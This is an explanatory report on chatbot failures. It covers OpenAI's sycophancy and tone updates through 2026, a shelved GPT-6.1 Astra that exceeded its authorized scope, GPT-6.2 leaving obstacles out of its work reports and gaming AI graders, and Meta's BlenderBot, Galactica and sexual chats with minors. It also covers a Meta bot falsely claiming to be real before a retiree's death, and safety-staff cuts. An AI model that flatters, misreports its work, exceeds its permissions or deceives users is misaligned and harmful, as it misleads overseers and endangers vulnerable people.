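OpenAI also extended its written rules. In late October it added signs of delusion and mania to the self-harm section of the Model Spec and told models to acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs. A new section discouraged language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. In May, OpenAI had admitted that its work on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. By August 2026 it was reporting test results for emotional reliance in a system card, which is good evidence that it had closed this particular gap.

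### GPT-4o's retirement and the changes of tone in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 15 days after confirming the date. By then, families and users had filed lawsuits over conversations with the model. Outside developers could still use GPT-4o in their own products at that time.

Users continued to protest model retirements after OpenAI ended the compromise of August 2025 by retiring GPT-4o. GPT-5.6 is due to leave ChatGPT on December 23, 2026, and some users called the news "painful", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026). Their reasons differ somewhat from those of GPT-4o's admirers. Several praised GPT-5.6 for its writing, its grasp of nuance or its usefulness in security research, and complained that GPT-6 summarizes too much. People can miss an old model because the new one is worse at something they need, so OpenAI cannot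 treat every such complaint as a wish for flattery.

Meanwhile the company kept adjusting the newer models' manner.

| Date | Model | Change OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer, with small compliments |
| January 22, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| February 10, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 3, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and dead ends |
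| March 16, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 28, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer very long or bullet-heavy answers |
| October 29, 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | Shorter and less flattering |

In January OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt. An update 19 days later made the model more measured. OpenAI did not say in the notes whether the second change corrected the first. The teasers OpenAI removed in March are more suspicious, because such phrases keep people reading and clicking whether or not they learn anything. A reward signal that favors longer conversations could have encouraged them, but OpenAI did not give a cause.

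With these notices, OpenAI has partly kept its promise about communication. It now announces changes that it would once have considered too small to mention, but none of the entries from January to May 2026 lists a known limitation of the new tone.

### A failed self-harm test in August 2026

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users new versions of GPT-5.6. Plus and Pro subscribers got the larger one, Sol, and people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan got the smaller one, Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for this release, reports that Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. It also reports that Sol scored 55.0 on HealthBench, a set of health questions graded against physicians' criteria, up from 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant.

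The card also reports that Sol did worse than GPT-5.5 Instant, by a statistically significant margin, in simulated conversations about self-harm. These are part of a test in which OpenAI's models have long conversations with a difficult simulated user about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user reacts to what the model says, so each conversation can develop differently, and graders check every reply. Microsoft needed a test of this kind before it launched Sydney.

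OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that undesirable responses had not increased when it tried the model with real users. It promised to monitor the product and investigate why the two results differed.

OpenAI made a similar decision in April 2025. Both times, a test before release pointed to a problem, an experiment with real users looked fine, and the company relied on the experiment. In May 2025, it had promised to block launches based on indirect evidence even when such experiments looked good.

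The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. The 2026 experiment tested for harmful answers, whereas the 2025 one mostly measured whether users were pleased. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use. OpenAI also published the bad result on the day of the launch. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT's traffic, so a limited experiment could easily include too few of them to detect a moderate increase in bad replies. If one in every 1,000 such conversations contains a seriously bad reply and the rate doubles, an experiment with 1,000 of them would include two cases on average instead of one. The card does not give the number of conversations in the experiment.

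The August card was also the first to include tests designed for users under 18, which showed no statistically significant difference from the earlier models. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 followed its safety policy in 91% to 94% of difficult conversations with teenagers, compared with 77% to 80% previously, according to the Japanese outlet マイナビニュース's *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026).

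### GPT-6 Luna: less flattery and more errors

OpenAI released GPT-6 in ChatGPT on October 7, 2026, and extended it to the free and Go plans the next day, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Paying users got GPT-6 Sol, and the others got GPT-6 Luna. On October 29, OpenAI updated Luna to give shorter answers with less "overly flattering" language.

Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* expected the update to remove openings such as "Excellent question!" from most replies. OpenAI had added "Good question" to GPT-5 as a sign of warmth fourteen months earlier. The update applied to people on the free and Go plans and those using ChatGPT without an account. Subscribers got the new version only after using up their GPT-6 messages.

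OpenAI's safety report showed that the new version also made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna had made in August. Infobae points out that the error rates appear only in a chart, with no figures in the text. The health scores are in tables, and they fell on all four versions of HealthBench.

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-6 Luna, October 7 | GPT-6 Luna, October 29 |
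|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

Shorter answers may leave things out, but this explains less of the fall in the main HealthBench score than it seems to, because OpenAI had already adjusted the scores for length. The average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. In August, the adjustment took 2.99 points off the main score for every 500 characters above 2,000. If OpenAI used the same formula in October, the unadjusted score fell by about 4.5 points, from 58.5 to 54.0. The adjustment offsets roughly half of that drop, leaving the published fall of 2.2 points.

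Length does account for the difference from August. GPT-5.6 Luna's answers averaged 1,567 characters, and its unadjusted score was 50.7. GPT-6 Luna therefore got more right in total, even after the October update, but its answers were almost twice as long. Free users got worse health answers than in the first three weeks of October, but not clearly worse than in the summer.

The score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The newer score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the older score had a similar standard error, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 40 times.

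The cause of the errors is hard to identify because OpenAI again combined two changes in one update. Shortening the responses may have removed qualifications that made some statements accurate. Training against flattery may have made the model blunter and more confident. Retraining may also have reduced accuracy in some way unrelated to either aim. OpenAI could separate these explanations by training one version to be brief and another to be less flattering, then running the same six measures on each.

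The loss of accuracy was a side effect rather than an overcorrection in the usual sense, since nobody showed that Luna had become rude or needlessly critical. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI had tests that detected the problem, and it published the results. It then accepted the loss without explaining why. Perhaps its standard was that Luna should stay better than the August model, which it did on factual errors.

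OpenAI's announcement of the update was much less informative than its safety report. Mixed, a website about AI, pointed out that the release note contained no sample conversations or comparative results for flattery. Readers could learn how much the update had reduced accuracy on health questions, but not how much it had reduced flattery. At the end of October, OpenAI's main list of changes to ChatGPT had an entry dated October 29 about usage allowances but none about Luna's tone, so the description that reporters quoted was evidently published elsewhere.

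### Flattery as measured by outsiders

Independent tests suggest that sycophancy is still common, although they measure it differently from OpenAI. SycEval asked GPT-4o and two rival models questions about mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 57% of cases, slightly less often than the others. Most of these changes corrected a wrong first answer. Across all cases, the three models changed a right answer to a wrong one about 15% of the time.

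In a Stanford study of AI advice, published in *Science* in March 2026, researchers gave 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, descriptions of personal dilemmas. Tom's Guide reports that the models sided with the user 49% more often than people did. For example, if people sided with the user in 40 of 100 disputes, the models would do so in about 60 on average.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's drop from 14.5% to under 6%, which compares two of its own models on prompts it chose and answers it graded. A chatbot could flatter much less than its predecessor and still take the user's side more often than a friend would. The *Science* figure also covers models from several companies, and the study, published in March, could not have included the models that ChatGPT used by the autumn. Checking OpenAI's claims of progress would require a series of independent tests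 that ask ChatGPT the same questions after each update, and nobody has published one.

The *Science* study also had about 2,400 participants, who preferred the flattering answers and came away more convinced that they were right. This is the most useful finding for OpenAI's release process because it means an A/B test based on users' preferences will tend to favor a sycophantic model, even if the users are sincere. Adding more users makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

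### GPT-6.1 Astra and the launch gate

OpenAI has promised to block launches when models fail. On September 28, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, part of its most capable line of models, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. An assistant with that fault might change files elsewhere when asked to tidy one folder.

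This is the strongest public evidence that a behavior test at OpenAI can stop a launch. The model was capable and had a planned release date, and withholding it gave competitors time. The block was specific to this model, as OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26.

The case is weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model over its tone or flattery. A model that exceeds its permissions can delete data or break into systems, so this fault is close to the security risks that OpenAI already treated as grounds for blocking a release. The company shipped GPT-5.6 Sol despite the worse self-harm result, and the new GPT-6 Luna despite more factual errors. There is no public example of it holding back a ChatGPT model for being too agreeable, though such a case might never become public, because staff could retrain the model without announcing it.

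OpenAI released the next Astra in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most evaluations of whether they act as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that they had become easier to talk into fulfilling harmful requests, and adjusted what they refuse. The summary does not compare them with the shelved version, so it does not show how much the original fault improved.

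Leaving out obstacles resembles flattery because it gives the user a more pleasing account than the facts support. In a second post, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi argues that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is one critic's impression after early use, and he has long worried about such models. If he is right, AI graders' ratings now play the role that users' thumbs-up ratings played earlier.

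Altman acknowledged at the launch that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with" and said this would be a priority for upcoming releases. In May 2025 the company had said that personality problems should block a launch, but eighteen months later it released a model whose personality its chief executive thought still needed work.

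## Meta: public demos and written rules, from Galactica to companion personas

OpenAI's written rules discouraged flattery before April 2025, but its training rewarded flattery anyway. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the written rules were part of the failure, because until August 2025 they allowed a chatbot to talk romantically with a child. Meta had also been embarrassed twice in 2022, when research demonstrations repeated conspiracy claims and invented scientific papers.

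### BlenderBot 3 and its conspiracy claims

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public web page in early August 2022. The chatbot ran on a large language model, could search the internet and had a long-term memory. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a plan to collect people's conversations with the chatbot and train later versions on them. Tay had adapted to its users while it was live, whereas Meta's plan left time between a conversation and the next round of training, when staff could remove abuse.

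Within days, BlenderBot had claimed that Donald Trump was still president, Information Age reported. It also wrote that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich", according to a screenshot described by Fortune (2022). Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who posted the screenshot, later broke the main stories about Meta's chatbots and children. BlenderBot also called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "too creepy and manipulative".

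Meta left the demo running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, wrote on August 8 that some replies were "painful to see" but that public tests were necessary to make such systems robust. She also pointed to the conditions of use, which Meta (2022) added to its announcement. Users had to be over 18, acknowledge that the bot could make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. The last condition protects Meta's reputation more than the bot, since the people who attacked Tay would have agreed to it and attacked anyway.

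Users had flagged 0.11% of the bot's responses as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off topic. Government Technology bases these shares on 260,000 conversations, but Pineau mentioned only 70,000. The larger number may count single messages, in which case users flagged about 286 as inappropriate. The true number of offensive replies was probably higher, because users trying to get an offensive reply have little reason to report it.

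Meta used the data it collected to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* presents the model, which learned from the feedback of American adults who had agreed to share their chats. The developers report that people preferred the new model and that it gave safer responses in difficult conversations. Although they were evaluating their own work, this is better evidence for testing in public than Microsoft offered after Tay.

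### Galactica's false papers

Three months later Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for science. Meta trained it on a selected collection that included 48 million scientific papers, along with molecules and proteins written as text, instead of the broad crawl of the web that most language models learn from. The company advertised that Galactica could summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles.

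*Galactica* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports a score of 20.4% on a set of difficult math problems, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times as large. This was a research advance for its time, but a tool advertised as solving math problems still failed about four out of five in this test.

Scientists began sharing Galactica's bad answers within hours, according to an MIT Technology Review article archived in the AI Incident Database. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked about things he knew personally and found every answer wrong or biased, though each "sounded right and authoritative". In AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, he warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes". Gary Marcus had Galactica write an encyclopedia entry about him and judged 85% of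 it false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science*. AI Weirdness gave the model the start of a sentence about approved medical uses for Bigfoot's toenail clippings, and the model completed it with leg ulcers and psoriasis.

Vice reported that Galactica also credited real authors with papers that do not exist. Training on genuine papers does not prevent this and may make the false citations more convincing. Citations have a regular form, and a model trained on millions of them learns which surnames go with which subjects and what paper titles sound like. It can then produce a title that a particular scientist could plausibly have written. Without a lookup, the model cannot reliably distinguish that title from a real one. Marcus said that a decent system could check such information online.

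Meta took the demo down on November 17, after three days. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it" and added, "Happy?" Asking it about Bigfoot could fairly be called misuse, but Black had used it as any researcher would use a new reference tool.

Pineau gave a more persuasive defense a year later, telling VentureBeat that Galactica was a research project with a low-key release and that people had expected of it what they would expect of a product. She also said that it invented things less often than other models, but the article gives no figures for this. Meta had raised those expectations itself by advertising that Galactica could write encyclopedia articles. AI Weirdness considered this advertising the real problem, since other language models had the same flaws but Meta had presented Galactica as one that worked.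 *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident* supported the researchers but said that Meta would have done better to assess the model more fully before opening the demo.

ChatGPT appeared two weeks later with the same weakness, and had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. OpenAI had acknowledged in its announcement that the chatbot could give plausible but wrong answers. The comparison supports Pineau's view that presentation mattered, although the two systems also had different purposes, and an invented reference does more damage in a scientific paper than in casual writing.

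### What Meta took from Galactica

Pineau said the two lessons were to manage a release more carefully and to publish a guide to responsible use with the model. Meta applied the first to Llama, its next large language model, in February 2023 by requiring researchers to fill out a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun said that after Galactica "people threw vitriol at our face". A week after the release, someone posted a link to the model on 4chan, the message board whose users had attacked Tay. In July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use.

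These two lessons were about who gets a model and what they expect of it, not about how a chatbot should behave toward the people who use Meta's apps.

### How a written standard shapes a chatbot

Large chatbot companies keep internal documents that define which answers are acceptable. Meta has not published its procedure, but such a document typically affects the product in four steps:

1. Policy and legal staff write rules, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers.
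2. Employees and contractors grade the model's answers against the examples.
3. The grades feed into post-training.
4. Testers use the same rules to decide what counts as a failure.

Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she is lonely, and the model drafts a kind reply and a flirtatious one. If the standard forbids flirting with minors, the grader must reject the flirtatious reply. If the standard allows it, the grader chooses between them on other grounds, such as which is livelier. After many such choices, the model flirts more often, and a tester who applies the same standard reports nothing wrong.

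A bad rule is harder to find than a bug such as xAI's faulty update of July 2025, because a chatbot that follows the rule is working as specified. For the problem to be noticed, someone has to object to the rule itself.

Outsiders can seldom do that because most companies keep these documents secret, though OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Willison (2025) found Meta's reasons for secrecy understandable but called such texts some of the best documentation of how a chatbot should behave.

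### The Wall Street Journal's tests

Meta's chatbots were once unusually cautious. In a 2023 contest at the Defcon hacker conference, participants tried to make several companies' bots misbehave, and Meta's was much harder to lead astray than its rivals, but also more boring. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports, citing people familiar with the episode, that Zuckerberg was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta then exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

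Over several months beginning in January 2025, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and with companion personas, characters created by Meta or its users. Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the tester began by stating an age and school grade. So did bots using the licensed voices of celebrities, including the wrestler and actor John Cena. Meta AI often resisted at first or changed the subject, for example to building a snowman, but testers could regularly get past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

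A Meta spokesman called the tests "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The Journal's reporters were looking for failures, and their conversations do not show how often real teenagers had such chats. But Meta's staff had found the same problem. One employee wrote in an internal note that the bot would break its rules "within a few prompts", even after a user gave their age as 13. Other employees had warned that the exception for romance would give minors access to sexual role-play and adults access to sexualized characters presented as children.

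Zuckerberg approved a ban on teenagers using user-made characters in late 2024, after senior executives joined the lobbying, according to employees and documents from the time. The spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Three days after the Journal's article appeared on April 26, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* found that accounts registered to minors could not open the tool for making and finding these characters.

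Meta also gave teenagers' accounts a separate version of Meta AI that refused to go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit talk in the celebrity voices. But in the days before the Journal published its article, the assistant still often played out romantic scenes with users who said they were underage. The new limit seems to have depended on the birth date in the account rather than on what the user wrote. A sexualized schoolgirl character was also still available two months after the Journal sent Meta transcripts of conversations with it.

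Meta's safety staff were also under pressure to loosen restrictions. In March, Ella Irwin, the company's head of generative AI safety, had told a conference that guardrails across the industry had been an "overcorrection" and that many companies were rolling some of them back. She was partly right, since Microsoft's Zo had refused to discuss whole religions, but limits on sexual role-play with children are a poor example of excessive caution.

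### The leaked content standards

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It was more than 200 pages long and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News published the Reuters report as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

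The best-known rule allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also included sample dialogue, which shows that the problem with the rule was not just loose wording. The table describes the situation when Reuters published its findings.

| Subject | What the standards allowed | After Reuters asked |
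|---|---|---|
| Romantic talk with a child | Yes, with a limit on sexual descriptions of children under 13 | Meta removed the passages |
| Romantic role-play with an adult | Yes | No change |
| False medical information | Yes | No change |
| A false story about a living person | Yes, with a statement that it was untrue | No change |
| An argument that one race is less intelligent | Yes, as an exception to the ban on hate speech | No change |
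| A bot's claim to be a real person | No restriction | No change announced |

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages on children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent.

Stone's statement and the document can both be accurate if Meta had a general policy against such talk and a working manual that permitted some of it. In that case the manual mattered more, because people used it to train the bots. Even in a 200-page document, a rule with several worked examples is hard to explain as a slip, especially after so many departments had approved it. According to the document, its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" answers. They set a minimum, and in training a minimum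 determines which answers graders may accept.

The rules on false statements are easier to defend, because no company can guarantee accurate answers, and Meta may have measured accuracy separately and kept this document for other risks. But one example allowed a bot to say that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A false claim about cancer treatment is a health risk, so it belongs in a document about risks.

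The standards also prohibited definitive medical advice in language such as "I recommend". Like Zo's topic blocks, this rule depended too much on wording. It barred a bot from recommending a sensible treatment but allowed it to describe a useless one as typical.

Evelyn Douek, who teaches at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She distinguished between a platform that lets users post troubling content and a company whose own product writes it. Meta had long experience with users' posts, and a rule based only on whether content is tolerable suits those better than it suits a chatbot's output.

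### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

The standards did not restrict bots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them. The same day it reported on the standards, Reuters published the story of a man who had believed a bot's claim to be real. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) is based on interviews with the man's family and transcripts they supplied.

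Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused and gotten lost in his own neighborhood. He began exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a variant of a character Meta had introduced in 2023 with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. Meta had deleted the original group of 28 characters within a year but kept this version.

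He first sent Billie only the letter "T", apparently by mistake. The bot's messages soon became flirtatious, although he never asked for romantic role-play. He also told it about his stroke and confusion. It proposed a meeting, and when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it said it was. It then gave him a New York street address and a door code.

On the evening of March 25, 2025, he set off to catch a train, though his family pleaded with him not to go. He fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick and injured his head and neck. He died on March 28, after three days on life support.

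He was making the trip because he believed a woman was waiting for him. The bot did not directly cause his fall, and a man in his condition might have fallen on another errand. His daughter Julie said she could accept that the bot told him what he wanted to hear, but asked, "why did it have to lie?" She thought he would probably have doubted that anyone was waiting in New York if the bot had not assured him it was real.

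Meta had put a warning at the top of the conversation that a computer generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The profile showed "AI" in small type below the name and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, beside the picture. The exchange was only about a thousand words long, so the drift that Microsoft found in very long Bing conversations cannot explain Billie's replies.

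Meta declined to comment on the death. Four months later, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta characters still flirted, claimed to be real and suggested meetings. Billie invited the reporter to a real rooftop bar in Manhattan. In the Journal's earlier tests, a character presented as a high school student had also proposed meeting at a real cafe within six blocks of the tester.

Current and former employees also told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's wish to increase engagement, and two people said Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. This agrees with the Journal's account, but Horwitz wrote for both outlets and may have used some of the same sources. Zuckerberg has argued publicly that most people have fewer friends than they would like and that digital companions could help. Wongbandue's widow, Linda, thought they might help depressed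 people her age, but she objected to the bots being romantic.

### New limits for teenagers

Meta's next changes mostly concerned minors. After the Reuters report, it announced its chatbots would no longer discuss sensitive topics with teenagers. In October 2025, it said AI chats for teenagers would follow limits modeled on the PG-13 film rating. It also previewed controls that would let parents block particular characters or turn off all character chats. These rules could affect many teenagers. Fortune (2025) cites a Common Sense Media study in which more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions, from any company, and half used them regularly.

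In January 2026, before those controls had arrived, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide. The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors* reports that teenagers could still use Meta AI, with protections for their age. The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software identified as probably teenagers. This partly closed the gap the Journal had found in the earlier limits, which users could get around by giving a false birth date.

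Meta said parents had asked for more insight and control, and that it would bring the characters back in a version focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. The Hans India's *Meta Pauses AI Character Access for Teens Ahead of New Safety Update* notes that the announcement came days before a child safety trial in New Mexico. It is unclear whether Meta had restored the characters for teenagers by December 2026.

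In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents when a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). On October 5 it extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations, as Hutchinson (2026) explains in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*. The topic list covers the past seven days and is available worldwide, according to CoRRiENTE's *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に* (2026).

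Showing parents only topics respects a teenager's privacy, but it would be a weak check against the failures of 2025, which were in the bots' replies. A parent who saw "relationships" on the list would not learn that the bot had flirted. The suspension was a much stronger measure because it did not depend on parents noticing anything. None of these changes would have protected Wongbandue, who was an adult.

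### Whether 2022 and 2025 form one sequence

Meta's failures in 2022 and 2025 had different causes. In 2022, a research group released BlenderBot 3 and Galactica before they were ready, and the models gave false answers that the group did not want. The romantic talk in 2025 came from products whose rules permitted it. A guide to responsible use and a form for researchers would not have changed those rules, so Meta might have written them even if it had learned everything it could from Galactica.

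Meta's chatbots also did not always follow the 2025 policy. The standards did not prohibit Billie's claim to be real, but the employee's note described sexual talk with a self-declared 13-year-old as a violation. The Journal had found both permissive rules and poor enforcement.

Meta relied on warnings to users throughout. BlenderBot's users had to accept that it might say false things, the standards allowed a false story if it was labeled, and Billie's chats began with a notice. A warning is reasonable protection for adults who volunteer to test a research demo, but it does little for a confused man or a 13-year-old. Meta had opened BlenderBot only to adults, so it had already seen a reason to keep minors away from an unpredictable chatbot, yet it let users as young as 13 use its later chatbots.

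Meta's clearest repeat failure took less than four months. In April 2025 the Journal showed that Meta's bots would carry on sexual conversations with minors, and in May state attorneys general wrote to the company about the findings (South Carolina Attorney General, 2025). Meta changed the product for teenagers' accounts, but the passage allowing romantic talk with children stayed in the standards until Reuters asked about it in August. Anyone training a new model during those months could have followed the old rule and brought the behavior back. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had changed how it approves such rules or only removed the ones a reporter had found.

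## Safety staff: cuts, departures and warnings before release

Meta allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic role-play despite warnings from its employees. People at the other four companies also raised doubts before some of their chatbots' failures. All five companies have lost or reorganized staff whose job was to raise such doubts, and many former employees see a connection between those changes and the failures.

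Their claim, stated precisely, is that a company becomes more likely to repeat a failure when it loses people who knew about earlier failures or could stop a launch. This could happen in three ways:

1. Lost memory. The people who dealt with the last failure leave, and their successors don't know what to look for. The next failure should then resemble an old one and surprise everyone still at the company.
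2. Fewer tests. The remaining staff know what to look for but lack the time. The next failure should then be one that an ordinary test would have caught, if anyone had run it.
3. Less authority. Staff find the problem and report it, but managers launch the product anyway. There should then be warnings from before the release, and failures should also occur where nobody has lost a job.

### Staff changes and the failures around them

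The table lists the main reported changes, with a chatbot or AI failure before and after each.

| Date | Company | Staff change | Failure before | Failure after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google | Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left the Ethical AI team | Google Photos labels, 2015 | Bard advertisement, February 2023 |
| September 2022 | Meta | Closed the Responsible Innovation team | BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Galactica, November 2022 |
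| October 2022 | Microsoft | Reduced the ethics and society team to about seven people | Tay, 2016 | Sydney, from November 2022 |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Eliminated the rest of that team | Sydney, February 2023 | Copilot's "SupremacyAGI" replies, February 2024 |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up the Responsible AI team | Galactica, November 2022 | Sexual chats with minors, reported in April 2025 |
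| January 2024 | Google | Moved most of the Responsible Innovation team | Bard advertisement, February 2023 | Gemini's pictures of people, February 2024 |
| May and October 2024 | OpenAI | Closed the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams | Meaningless answers, February 2024 | Flattering update, April 2025 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | Merged the Model Behavior team into a larger group | Flattering update, April 2025 | Goblins, November 2025 |
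| December 2025 | xAI | Three senior safety staff announced their departures | "Spicy" videos, August 2025 | Sexualized images on X, from late December 2025 |
| September 2026 | Google | Moved the AI responsibility team out of DeepMind | Health answers in AI Overviews, January 2026 | Too early to judge |

Almost every change to the safety staff came before a failure, but that alone is weak evidence of a link, because both are frequent. If a company reorganized its safety staff every 18 months, two thirds of its failures would come in the year after a reorganization even if the two were unrelated.

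A statistical test would need yearly staff numbers for each company, and these are hard to get. In 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics team. A year later it declined to give figures, according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Alex Hanna, who had left the team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Marian Croak, who led the work, said her teams were still growing. Without such numbers, the best evidence is what staff did before particular releases.

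### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's timeline seems to fit the claim well. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the ethics and society team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, the company moved most of them to other groups, leaving about seven. A month later, a user in India complained about the chatbot Sydney. Bing Chat launched in February 2023, and on March 6 Microsoft told the remaining members that it was eliminating their team.

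Microsoft eliminated the team a month after the launch, so only the October reduction could have contributed to Sydney. Tay came years before either cut. Microsoft's chatbot failures since it eliminated the team have been smaller than Tay or Sydney, while a simple version of the claim implies they should have been larger.

A full team would probably not have foreseen Sydney's hostility. Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a 2023 New York Times article, describes warnings that ethicists and other employees wrote in about May 2022. They feared that the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. After the launch, the ethics team warned that users might become dependent on Bing or believe it was human. These concerns were sensible, and the last one resembles what later happened to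 Thongbue Wongbandue with Meta's chatbot. But none of the reported warnings was about a bot that threatened users or declared its love for them.

Microsoft's defense, which Yusuf Mehdi repeated on WFAE (2023), an American public radio station, is that a lab test can find only so much. If so, staffing probably had little to do with the failures. But acting on the complaints from India that Matsakis described would have required only someone to pass them on, not more testers.

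In a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, the team warned that prompts naming only an artist and a medium produced pictures almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in several countries without blocking those names, while Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Under either account, the team could apparently advise on a release but not block it.

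Microsoft also said the work had moved elsewhere. John Montgomery, the vice president who reorganized the team, told members that more of the effort would go into individual product teams. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Ethicists on product teams may hear about designs earlier than those in a central office, but they probably find it harder to object to a launch when their own manager is responsible for the launch date.

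### The review of Bard

Shortly before Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, it asked employees to try the chatbot. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee had called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

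Two members of Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, wrote a risk evaluation in March and recommended blocking the release. Two people told the Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation.

Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and added more risks to it. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

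This limit seems to have applied well beyond Bard. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions such as research papers and Google Cloud's releases. AI research involving children or biometrics also required a review.

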